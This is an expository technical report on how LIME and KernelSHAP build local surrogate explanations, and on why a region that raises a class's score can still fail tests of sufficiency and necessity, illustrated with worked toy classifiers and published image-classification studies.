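# Faithfulness of LIME and other local surrogate explanations: why a highlighted region can raise a class's score and still not reproduce the prediction

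## How LIME turns a prediction into a highlighted region

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a machine-learning classifier's predictions one at a time. It alters an input many times, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, the explanation is the same photograph with a few patches highlighted. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025. Despite this popularity, it is not fully settled what the highlighted patches reveal about the classifier's decision.

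A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each of its classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, even if that probability is low. For one photograph in the 2016 paper, Google's Inception network gave 0.32 to electric guitar, 0.24 to acoustic guitar and 0.21 to Labrador. It therefore predicted electric guitar, although the guitar in the picture is acoustic.

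Explaining single predictions is useful because a classifier's accuracy on held-out data can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one post picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. For images, they deliberately built a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they also saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

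### From image to coefficients

The public LIME code differs from the 2016 paper at nearly every step. The description below uses the repository's defaults because most users run those.

LIME first uses an algorithm called quickshift to divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In one example from *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the method, quickshift produces 72 superpixels.

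The program next makes altered copies of the image, called perturbed inputs. Each copy is defined by a vector z with one entry per superpixel, 1 for "show" and 0 for "hide". The program makes 1,000 of these vectors and sets each entry by a fair coin flip, except in the first vector, which is all ones and represents the untouched image. It replaces each hidden superpixel with a fill, by default the superpixel's own mean colour, so a patch of fur becomes a flat brown patch. Both the fill and the way the image is cut into superpixels can change the explanation, as a later section discusses. The classifier then processes all 1,000 images, and the program stores the probabilities.

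Not every copy counts equally. The program measures the distance D between z and the all-ones vector as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For on/off vectors this works out as

D = 1 − √(share of superpixels shown)

and the copy's weight, which the literature calls the kernel, is

π(z) = √exp(−D² / 0.25²)

The untouched image gets a weight of 1, an image with half its superpixels showing gets about 0.50, and one with only five of 72 showing gets about 0.013.

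Last comes the fit. The program picks one class, writes f(z) for the probability that the classifier gave that class on copy z, and looks for a linear model

g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ

that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The first term is the weighted squared error over all the copies. The second, Ω, penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper, it limits the model to at most K non-zero weights. The public code instead uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and keeps every superpixel in the model. The fitted model g is the local surrogate, and each wᵢ is the coefficient of one superpixel. The highlighted region consists of the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

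| Choice | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Public image code |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Fill | grey | mean colour of each superpixel |
| Sampling | random number of parts, then random parts | coin flip for each part |
| Distance | L2 (straight-line) suggested for images | cosine, kernel width 0.25 |
| Fit | Lasso selects K parts, then least squares | ridge regression on all parts |
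| Parts shown | 10 in the guitar example | 5 |

By default the code repeats the fit for each of the five most probable classes, reusing the same 1,000 images. Each fit covers only one class, and no term in the objective compares the scores of two classes, such as electric guitar and Labrador.

The word "local" in the method's name calls for some caution, because the surrogate mostly describes images with about half their patches flattened. With 72 coin flips per copy, about 95% of the copies show between 28 and 44 superpixels, and their weights run from roughly 0.32 to 0.68. Copies that closely resemble the original are rare, and so are nearly empty ones. The chance that a copy shows exactly five of the 72 superpixels is around three in a thousand trillion.

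Garreau and Mardaoui derive an exact expression for what LIME's coefficients estimate, which becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. The coefficient of superpixel j is then the class's mean score over copies that show j minus its mean score over copies that hide it. A coefficient of 0.1 means that the class's probability was, on average, ten percentage points higher when the superpixel was visible. The default kernel is narrower, so this interpretation is approximate, but it is still the right one to use. Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, so more sampling removes noise but doesn't help if a linear model fits the classifier poorly.

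### Text, tabular data and KernelSHAP

For text, LIME uses words instead of superpixels and deletes them rather than painting over them. A blog post that accompanied the paper, *LIME* (2016), uses the sentence "I hate this movie", whose altered copies include "I hate movie" and "I this movie". One would expect the coefficient of "hate" to stand out. Unlike the image version, the text code first picks how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which words. Its 5,000 samples therefore include some nearly empty texts, though these get low weight.

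The same post gives an example of how to read the coefficients. A random forest gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME assigned 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Subtracting both coefficients from 0.57 gives a predicted probability of 0.31 without those words. Removing the two words from the message did lower the classifier's probability to about 0.31, so LIME worked as intended in this case, where the effects of the two words add up.

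Tabular data needs a different method, because a value such as a person's age cannot be switched off. According to the LIME package's documentation, the tabular version divides each numerical column into quartiles by default. It draws new values using statistics of the training data, and a feature counts as "on" when the drawn value falls in the same bin as the original. By default, it uses 5,000 samples, Euclidean distance, and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

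KernelSHAP is LIME's closest relative. Lundberg and Lee presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they object that LIME's kernel, loss and penalty are heuristic choices. They keep the weighted linear fit but choose the weights so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values, a notion from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. With M parts in total and k of them showing, a sample's weight is proportional to

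(M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. Samples with very few or very many parts showing get the high weights. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) draws the contrast with LIME, which gives samples with few parts showing hardly any weight. The two methods can thus rank the same patches differently without either having made an error, because they average over different images. For tabular data there is a further difference, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes: KernelSHAP does no binning.

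### What the 2016 paper claimed

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They aimed instead for local fidelity, meaning that an explanation should match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". Features that matter across the whole data set may not matter for that instance, and vice versa.

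"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on classifiers simple enough to read directly. These were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, trained on reviews of books and DVDs, that used at most ten features for any one review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the features the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small text models, but it does not by itself show that LIME is faithful to a deep image network, because nobody has a list of the features such a network used.

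The paper warns that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, "there may not be a faithful explanation" among sparse linear models. It adds that explanations made of superpixels cannot capture some behaviour, such as that of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. It suggests estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user that estimate. The public code computes one as an R² score (the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces), over the same copies that it used to fit the surrogate.

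### Fidelity and faithfulness

In the 2016 paper, "faithful" mostly means that g approximates f well near the input. Many later writers use the word for a stronger claim, so the two meanings need separate names. Surrogate fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's over a stated set of inputs, and anyone with access to the classifier can compute it as a number. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier's decision depended on. This is a claim about causes inside the classifier, and no single number settles it. Knab and colleagues move from fidelity to faithfulness within one sentence when they define LIME's "fidelity issue", saying that the surrogate may fail to capture the model's behaviour and so the explanation may fail to reflect its decision-making process.

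For the sepia classifier, a surrogate could have excellent fidelity and still not reveal that the tint decided the prediction. With the default fill, the public code replaces each hidden patch with its own mean colour, which is still sepia, so the "retro" score would barely change whichever patches the program hides. A surrogate with every coefficient near zero would then match the classifier almost perfectly on all 1,000 copies. A surrogate may also miss the classifier's probabilities by a wide margin and still rank the most important patch first.

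The picture also leaves out the surrogate's intercept w₀, all its negative coefficients, and all but the five largest positive ones. A user who sees five bright patches on a guitar can easily take them for the reason the classifier answered "electric guitar", and may expect those patches alone to be enough for that answer.

Users can easily check whether the highlighted region reproduces the prediction, because LIME's code has an option that returns the region with everything else blacked out, and they can pass that image to the classifier. The label often changes. For example, the patches with the largest positive effect on the electric-guitar score can be classified as something else when shown alone. The coefficients may still be correct as averages over the images used to fit them, but those images had about half their patches visible and mean colours in the gaps, while the new image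 has only five patches on black.

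## Raising a class's score is not the same as being enough for the prediction

A region can have large positive coefficients, all of them correct, and still not be enough for the prediction. So if the highlighted patches alone get a different label from the whole photograph, that doesn't show that LIME picked the wrong patches.

Recall that a part's coefficient is roughly how much higher one class's average score is when the part is visible. Call this the part's contribution to the class. To define sufficiency, let c be the class that the classifier predicted for the whole input, and write f_c for its probability. A set of parts S is sufficient for the prediction if, with S shown and everything else hidden,

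f_c(S) > f_k(S) for every other class k

A region's contribution is its average effect on one class's score, taken over many inputs in which the other regions are present in some and removed in others. Whether the region is enough for the prediction depends on the scores of all the classes for a single input, the one that contains only that region.

A feature can raise a class's score without being enough for the prediction, even when the classifier only outputs yes or no. Mothilal and Tan (2020) point out in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that, for such a classifier, LIME's regression estimates the rate of yes outputs with the feature minus the rate without it. A feature that raises this rate from 5% to 45% has a coefficient of 0.40, but the classifier still outputs no 55% of the time when the feature is present.

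### A worked example

We can divide a photograph of a dog into region A and the rest, B. The classifier has three classes, and we can show or hide the two parts in four ways.

| Shown | Dog | Cat | Other | Label | Dog surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | dog | 0.6875 |
| A alone | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | cat | 0.4125 |
| B alone | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | other | 0.3125 |
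| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | other | 0.0375 |

The last column comes from a linear fit to the dog scores, with equal weight on all four rows. Dog's mean score is 0.55 with A and 0.175 without it, so A's coefficient is 0.375. For B the means are 0.50 and 0.225, which gives 0.275. The four dog scores average 0.3625, and each part is present half the time, so the intercept is 0.3625 − 0.375/2 − 0.275/2 = 0.0375. The surrogate is

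g = 0.0375 + 0.375·z_A + 0.275·z_B

It misses each of the four dog scores by only 0.0125, and its R² is about 0.997.

If LIME highlights one region, it highlights A, and the classifier labels A alone as a cat. The surrogate is accurate for A alone, giving 0.41 when the true score is 0.40, far below the 0.70 of the whole photograph. But it does not model the cat score, which A also raises, as a later section discusses.

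No improvement in the dog surrogate could fix this. Suppose the classifier had separate classes for tabby and Siamese cats, and split the 0.55 between them as 0.30 and 0.25. Dog would then have the highest score on A alone, at 0.40, so A would be sufficient. But all four dog scores would be the same as before, so LIME would return the same surrogate, and its coefficients therefore cannot be used to tell whether A is sufficient.

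The coefficients also cannot rank the two parts by sufficiency. If the cat class stays whole but the 0.60 that B alone gives to "other" is split among dozens of classes, none above 0.30, the classifier labels B alone as a dog and A alone as a cat, although A has the larger coefficient. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) scores the top features of LIME and SHAP separately for necessity and sufficiency, starting from the expectation that the top-ranked feature will score highest on both. That expectation is worth testing, but it does not follow from what a coefficient means.

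The example also shows the limits of what a good fit can establish. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) follows common practice in taking an R² close to 1 to mean that the surrogate accurately reflects the classifier's behaviour. Here the surrogate accurately reflects the dog score, but the label still changes. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) treats a good approximation as necessary for LIME's explanations to be meaningful, which is a safer claim.

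KernelSHAP would not help either. The Shapley value of A is again 0.375, the average of what A adds to an empty image (0.35) and what it adds to B (0.40). *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Shapley value as a feature's average marginal increase to the sufficiency of a random subset. It argues for testing particular subsets instead, since an average over all of them hides which ones are sufficient.

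### Stricter and looser meanings of "sufficient"

Researchers disagree about how much of the prediction a region must preserve. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, require that the label stay the same when they mask every pixel outside the region, and that no smaller subset of the region keep the label. A region can meet these conditions with a much lower score than the full image. A ResNet50 network gave one photograph of a wash basin a probability of 0.6 for that class. The small region they extracted got only 0.04, but the label was still "wash basin", so the remaining 0.96 must have been spread thinly over many other classes.

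*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) requires the score, averaged over random replacements for the hidden parts, to stay within a tolerance ε of the original score. If we use a single fixed fill instead of averaging, the wash-basin region fails for any ε below 0.56, and region A in the dog example fails for any ε below 0.30. Region A would still fail if the cat class were split in two, even though it would then keep the label.

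Mothilal and Tan's own test is harder to pass, because the prediction has to stay the same whatever values the other features take. They applied it to three tabular data sets on income and credit, with 200 random test cases. For each case they held one of LIME's or SHAP's top three features fixed and used two programs to search for changes to the other features that would flip the prediction. On Adult-Income and German-Credit the searches nearly always succeeded, so the top features' sufficiency was near zero. On LendingClub, LIME ranked the loan grade first in 98% of cases, but the grade's sufficiency was still below 20% in the search with DiCE, one of the two programs. Holding all the top features fixed together gave similarly low figures. These searches look for the worst case, so the results don't measure how often a highlighted region loses its label when the rest is merely hidden.

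In this report, a set of pixels is "sufficient" for a class if the network still gives that label when the rest of the image is hidden. A sufficient set can also lower the class's score when other pixels are present. Kelly and Chockler found a larger region of the wash-basin photograph that scored about 0.76, more than the whole image. Adding another set of pixels brought the score back down to 0.6, although the network labelled those pixels "wash basin" on their own.

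### Why a highlighted region can lose the label

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, object that importance rankings do not determine how large an explanation should be, do not account for how parts depend on each other, and concern only one class. For any of these reasons, the model may not assign the predicted label to a highlighted region.

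The simplest cause is that some of the evidence for the class lies outside the region. Suppose a classifier's score is a sum of 0.05 for an empty image, 0.25 from the five highlighted superpixels and 0.40 from the other 67. A linear surrogate fits this score perfectly. The whole image scores 0.70, but the region alone scores 0.30, which may or may not be higher than the scores of the other classes. Five is the default number of superpixels to display and isn't based on how many are needed to reproduce the prediction.

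*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of cut by hiding all but the 20% of image patches that LIME scored highest. A vision transformer's error on ImageNet-S rose from 9.7% to 32.7%. LIME ran the classifier only 20 times per image instead of the usual 1,000, so noisy coefficients probably account for part of the rise.

Another class can also overtake the predicted one, most easily when the original lead was small. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which searches directly for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a chosen class, includes a photograph that a vision transformer scored 0.47 for ice cream and 0.44 for chocolate sauce. Hiding a patch would change the label if it lowered the ice cream score by 0.04 and left the chocolate sauce score unchanged. In the dog example, the original lead was 0.45, but cat overtook dog when B was hidden because the dog score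 fell by 0.30 and the cat score rose by 0.30. The dog surrogate models only the fall in the dog score.

When regions interact, the surrogate itself goes wrong. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The mean output is 0.5 with A and 0 without it, so A's coefficient is 0.5, and by symmetry so is B's. The overall mean is 0.25, so the intercept is −0.25. The surrogate therefore gives A alone a score of 0.25, but the classifier gives it 0. The surrogate's R² is 0.67. A's coefficient is still a correct average, because half of the copies that show A also show B.

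If the classifier instead outputs 1 when either A or B is present, the coefficients are still 0.5 and 0.5 and R² is still 0.67, but each part is now sufficient by itself. The surrogates differ only in their intercepts, −0.25 for the first rule and 0.25 for this one. LIME's picture leaves the intercept out, so a user could not tell the two classifiers apart from the highlighted regions.

Garreau and Mardaoui analyse the image version of the "both" rule, using a classifier that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough. When the shape spans p superpixels and all copies are weighted equally, their general formula gives each of those superpixels a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1) and all others zero. (Their paper prints 1/2^p, which conflicts with the coefficient of 1 that they derive for a shape inside a single superpixel.) For a shape that spans two superpixels, the formula gives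 coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, as in the example above.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied text classifiers that require p particular words. In their approximations for long documents and a wide kernel, the coefficient of each required word is about 6/((p+1)(p+2)) higher than those of the irrelevant words, which is 0.5 for two required words and 0.3 for three. They reasonably count this in LIME's favour, since LIME finds exactly the words in the rule. But the coefficients can mislead a user who wants to know what would be enough for the prediction, because no single word in the rule triggers it.

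Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, describe a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive coefficient, with the largest for "good". The positive coefficient for "bad" is correct because the word completes the pair when "not" is present, but the classifier would call a review consisting only of "bad" negative.

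Lopardo and Garreau compare LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a short set of words that preserves the prediction at least 95% of the time when other words are removed at random. In one example, Anchors returns only "good". They also ran Anchors on logistic classifiers, where the true weight of every word is known, and compared the words it chose with an equal number of the most heavily weighted words. The overlap (shared words divided by all words in either set) averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. Some of the mismatch arises because Anchors can drop a required word once it occurs often enough, but a set that is enough for the prediction still doesn't have to consist of the most important words.

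Even a feature with a very large coefficient may not be enough for the prediction. Mothilal and Tan describe a classifier with three on/off features that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. If LIME weighted all eight combinations equally, its coefficients would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The classifier never outputs 1 without x₁, but x₁ alone brings the sum to only 0.4, so the output is 0.

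Interactions can also make a larger region worse than a smaller one. Kelly and Chockler found a region of a ladybug photograph that the ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" when shown alone. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph (their paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The model labelled the whole image "ladybug". So showing more patches does not always help, though it is a reasonable remedy for missing evidence.

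### Comparing the displayed coefficients with the actual score

A user can separate most of these causes with one more run of the classifier. Show it the highlighted region S alone, note the probabilities of all the classes, and compare the score of the originally predicted class with the surrogate's value for the same input:

g(S) = w₀ + (sum of the displayed coefficients)

LIME's fit already returns the numbers on the right-hand side. KDnuggets' *Explain NLP Models with LIME* (2022) lists LIME's outputs as the intercept, the coefficients, R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. A check using these numbers tests sufficiency. The tutorial for ELI5, a Python library for explaining classifiers, recommends removing the highlighted words to see if the outcome changes, which is closer to a test of necessity.

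The comparison is valid only if the area around the region is filled the same way as the hidden parts of the copies used in the fit. If those copies used mean colours, the image code's option to black out everything else makes the comparison invalid. The surrogate must also include all the parts. The image code includes them by default, but the text code first selects a limited number of words and fits only those, so its intercept includes the average effect of the rest. In the dog example, a surrogate fitted on A alone would have an intercept of 0.175 and a coefficient of 0.375. Their sum, 0.55, is the average score for dog when A is present and B is sometimes present, so it does not estimate the score for A alone.

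With the right surrogate, the fall in score from the whole input x to the region S splits exactly into three amounts:

f(x) − f(S) = [f(x) − g(x)] + (sum of the coefficients not displayed) + [g(S) − f(S)]

The undisplayed coefficients measure the evidence outside the region. The square brackets contain the surrogate's errors on the whole input and on the region. For the dog photograph, the equation is 0.30 = 0.0125 + 0.275 + 0.0125, so missing evidence accounts for nearly all of the fall. For the classifier that needs both A and B, it is 1 = 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25, so missing evidence accounts for half of the fall, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent the other half.

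The table shows the comparison for the examples so far and for a detector of a shape that spans exactly five superpixels, all of them highlighted. All the surrogates use equal weights.

| Classifier | Region shown | w₀ + displayed coefficients | Actual score | Score of whole input | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, other | A | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.70 | no |
| Needs A and B | A | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | no |
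| Needs A or B | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Weighted threshold | x₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Five-part shape | all five parts | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | yes |

If the actual score is close to the surrogate's value and both are well below the original score, LIME left some of the evidence out of the displayed region. The user can add the patches with the next-largest coefficients and score the region again.

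The comparison covers only one class, so it cannot detect a rival, and the dog surrogate passes it easily. The user therefore needs the full list of probabilities. If the original class kept nearly all of its score but no longer ranks first, the rival's gain caused the change. If its score fell a lot, as dog's did, the missing evidence and the rival both contributed, because 0.40 would have ranked first if the remaining probability had been split more evenly among the other classes.

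If the model's actual score for the highlighted region is far below the surrogate's value, this suggests that the region's effect depends on patches outside it. Adding those patches one at a time may then not improve the score until the right one is included, so it is better to try groups.

When the actual score is far above the surrogate's value, the region may contain a complete group of parts that work together, or a part that can stand in for others. The five-part shape is an extreme case, with a surrogate R² of only 0.16. By the standard in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, that makes the explanation unreliable, but LIME has found exactly the right five superpixels, and they reproduce the output in full. A region can therefore be sufficient even when a poor fit makes the coefficients bad predictors of the score.

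Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends on the surrogate's usual error, which the user can calculate from the perturbed inputs. A large gap is also harder to interpret on a real photograph than in these small examples. When the input has two parts, the region alone is one of the four inputs used to fit the surrogate. But hardly any perturbed copy of a photograph with 72 superpixels looks like five patches on a plain background, so the gap may partly reflect how the classifier scores an unnatural image.

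You et al. define a closely related quantity, the insertion error, as the absolute difference between the sum of the region's attributions and the actual rise in score when the region is added to an empty input. It uses the classifier's true score on the empty input, whereas the comparison above uses w₀. For region A in the dog example, the error is |0.40 − 0.05 − 0.375| = 0.025, and for the classifier that needs both parts, it is |0 − 0 − 0.5| = 0.5.

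They also prove that for some simple functions with interactions, no assignment of one number per feature can bring the total insertion error over all subsets below a certain bound. The bound they compute grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the result does not show that the error on a typical subset gets larger. But better sampling or a better choice of coefficients cannot bring the total error below the bound. If the explanation can assign a number to a group of features, the error can fall to zero. For the classifier that needs both A and B, a coefficient of 1 on the pair reproduces every output.

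## What the inverse of the highlighted region shows

Showing the highlighted region alone tests whether it is enough for the prediction. To find out whether the prediction needed the region, a user can hide it and show everything else. That second image is the inverse. Write N for all the parts of the input, S for the highlighted region and N∖S for the parts that remain when S is hidden. If c is the class that the classifier predicted for the whole input, S is necessary for the prediction when

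f_k(N∖S) > f_c(N∖S) for at least one other class k

A region is necessary for the predicted class c if hiding it changes the label. The definition requires no minimum drop in c's score, so when c's original lead was tiny, even a region with little influence can be necessary.

In formal logic, "x is necessary for y" means the same as "y is sufficient for x". Watson and colleagues point out that this equivalence doesn't carry over to causes. A cause x is sufficient for y if adding x would bring y about where both are absent, and necessary if taking x away would remove y where both are present. With images, the sufficiency test adds the region to a blank picture, and the necessity test removes it from the full picture. The classifier processes a different image in each test, so a user can't infer the result of one from the other.

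Necessity, like sufficiency, has stricter versions. Kelly and Chockler test whether the label changes, and they call a region "complete" if it passes both tests and no smaller part of it does. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes complete explanations in the same way. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses a stricter test, in which removing the region must bring the score to within ε of its value when every feature is replaced. In the three-class dog example, hiding region A changed the label from "dog" to "other", so A was necessary by the label test. But the dog score fell only to 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the empty image, so A fails the stricter test for any ε below 0.25. The rest of this section uses the label test.

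The two tests together have four possible outcomes.

| Region alone | Inverse | What this supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the label | loses it | enough and needed | the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat |
| keeps the label | keeps it | enough but redundant | A, if the classifier needs A or B |
| loses the label | loses it | needed but not enough | A, if the classifier needs A and B |
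| loses the label | keeps it | neither enough nor needed | A, if the classifier needs any two of A, B and C |

A has a coefficient of 0.5 in each of the last three rows. The earlier section worked this out for the "or" and "and" rules. For the rule that needs any two of three parts, the classifier outputs 1 in three of the four combinations that include A and in one of the four that don't, so the coefficient is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A user who sees only A highlighted, with its coefficient, can't tell which of the three rules applies.

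### A photograph of a dog and a cat

When the highlighted region alone keeps the predicted class and the inverse gets a different one, the region is both enough for the prediction and needed for it, as in the first row of the table. This is the result people are most likely to mistake for a contradiction. In the following constructed example, region A of a photograph contains a dog and region B contains a cat.

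| Shown | Dog | Cat | Other | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | dog |
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | dog |
| B alone | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | cat |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | other |

Fitting a linear surrogate to each animal's scores, with equal weight on all four rows, gives

dog: g = 0.1025 + 0.715·z_A − 0.135·z_B

cat: g = 0.1525 − 0.235·z_A + 0.565·z_B

For the class "dog", LIME highlights A. Shown alone, A gets "dog" with 0.90, and the inverse gets "cat" with 0.85. These results don't conflict, because the photograph has two animals in it and each region is a clear picture of one of them. The two surrogates even predict what happens. On A alone they give dog 0.82 and cat −0.08, and on B alone they give dog −0.03 and cat 0.72. (Nothing in the fit keeps a linear surrogate's outputs between 0 and 1.)

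The negative coefficients are also correct, but they are easy to misread. B's coefficient for dog is −0.135, the average of +0.03 and −0.30. When A is hidden, adding B raises the dog score from 0.02 to 0.05. When A is visible, adding B lowers the dog score from 0.90 to 0.60, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the cat class takes a large share. The negative coefficient therefore doesn't mean that the cat is evidence against a dog. A's coefficient for cat is likewise the average of +0.03 and −0.50.

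The dog explanation shows neither the negative coefficients nor the cat surrogate, so a user who sees only that picture may naturally assume that the unhighlighted part of the photograph is neutral background. The cat label on the inverse contradicts that assumption, but it doesn't contradict the dog surrogate. It also doesn't violate the consistency criteria that Schuster and Boge (2025) propose for explanation methods in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, because those criteria apply to comparisons between explanations of several predictions or models, and LIME has explained only one prediction here.

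Cat was already second in the full list of probabilities for the original photograph, at 0.35, so it isn't surprising that cat comes first once the dog is removed.

### Published cases

Kelly and Chockler show four photographs in which a region keeps the original label and its inverse gets a different one. A ResNet50 network labelled one photograph "ladybug", but labelled it "leaf beetle" with the region hidden. Hiding the region changed the label to "toilet seat" in a photograph of a wash basin, and to "guenon", another kind of monkey, in a photograph of a colobus monkey. A MobileNet network wrongly labelled the fourth photograph "ox", and labelled the inverse "moped".

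The regions in these photographs come from ReX, not LIME. ReX ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence on the label, then adds them in that order to a blank image while blanking out the same pixels in the photograph. It stops when the first image gets the original label with enough confidence and the second no longer does. The inverse therefore gets a different label by design. We can see from these cases which class replaces the original, but not how often the inverse would change label if the region were chosen in some other way.

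Kelly and Chockler also ran their procedure with LIME's ranking of the pixels instead of their own, and found that it could produce regions that pass both tests. So a LIME ranking can lead to the dog-and-cat pattern on real photographs. But their procedure lets the region grow until it passes, whereas LIME's default display stops at five superpixels. They report the sizes of the LIME regions but not the classes of the inverses. Shah and Sheppard (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, gave LIME's own highlighted regions back to the classifier, but not the inverses.

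The monkey is the easiest case to interpret. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relied on the muzzle to classify the monkey as "colobus", because it still gave the rest of the picture a monkey label. They also measured the distance between the original and inverse classes in the ImageNet hierarchy, the tree of categories behind the labels. The distance was usually modest, with a maximum of 24 steps. This fits the idea that a highlighted region often distinguishes closely related classes, although the figures would be more informative if compared with the distance between two classes picked at random.

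They describe the inverse class as characterising an image once all the relevant information has gone. This seems too strong for their wash-basin photograph. The network also labelled some pixels outside the region "wash basin" when they were shown by themselves. The inverse contains those pixels, yet the network labelled it "toilet seat". It is safer to say that without the region, the evidence for another class outweighed the remaining evidence for the original class.

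Vermeire and Martens developed a method that examines the inverse by hiding superpixels, starting with those whose removal lowers the predicted class's score most, until the label changes. In a photograph of a chihuahua, hiding two of the 37 superpixels, both near the nose, changed the label to "French bulldog". In another image, the label changed from "warplane" to "wing". They did not classify the hidden parts alone, so these cases don't show whether those parts are enough to reproduce the original prediction.

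An image doesn't have one fixed alternative class. In a photograph of a man in military uniform, blurring the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck changed the label to "mask". A search for superpixels whose removal would change the label to "suit" selected the name tag, ribbons and buttons. A search for "bow tie" selected ribbons and a button but left the tie in place. The class of the inverse therefore depends on exactly what the highlighted region includes, and adding or dropping one superpixel may change it.

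### How redundancy hides necessity

If a photograph contains two regions that are each enough for the prediction, hiding one of them may not change it. The earlier classifier, which outputs 1 when either A or B is present, still outputs 1 when only one of them is hidden. By the inverse test, neither part is necessary on its own, but the pair is, because hiding both changes the output to 0.

Mothilal and colleagues describe the difference using two terms from the philosophy of causation. A feature is a "but-for" cause if changing it alone would change the prediction. It is an "actual" cause, a weaker notion, if the prediction depends on it under some setting of the other features. For the "or" rule, A is an actual cause but not a but-for cause. LIME's coefficient is closer to the weaker notion because it averages A's effect over copies with B visible, where A makes no difference, and copies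 with B hidden, where A changes the output from 0 to 1. This gives the coefficient of 0.5.

Redundancy also makes the coefficients smaller. If any one of m parts is enough for an output of 1, each part's coefficient is 1/2^(m−1), because showing a part changes the output only when all the others are hidden. With five such parts the coefficient is 0.0625, the same as for a detector that requires all five. A region with a low coefficient may therefore be enough to produce the prediction by itself.

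A user can look for a backup by running LIME again on the inverse to explain the original class. Under the "or" rule, A stays hidden in every sample, so B's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.

Real networks do have backups of this kind. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) show a photograph of a goldfinch with three different regions, each of which is enough on its own for VGGNet to label the image "goldfinch" with high confidence. To find out how common this is, they divided each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. In most cases, this is a stricter test than keeping the label. About 80% of the images had such a group with ten patches or fewer, which is at most about a fifth of the picture.

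Their widest search found two or more groups with no patch in common in about 18% of the images, and a narrower one found them in 13%. When two groups were allowed to share one patch, the widest search found several in at least 31%. These figures are probably underestimates, since no search tried every combination. The paper also gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping groups per image, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 79% of the images had only one. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same kind of search to superpixels, the units that LIME uses, and shows several sufficient groups for one image, using a ResNet50.

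Shitole and colleagues conclude that a list of alternative combinations of regions describes a network's decision better than a single map of weights does. They note that LIME's linear function "does not guarantee consistency with the classifier on its sub-images". The highlighted region alone and its inverse are both sub-images.

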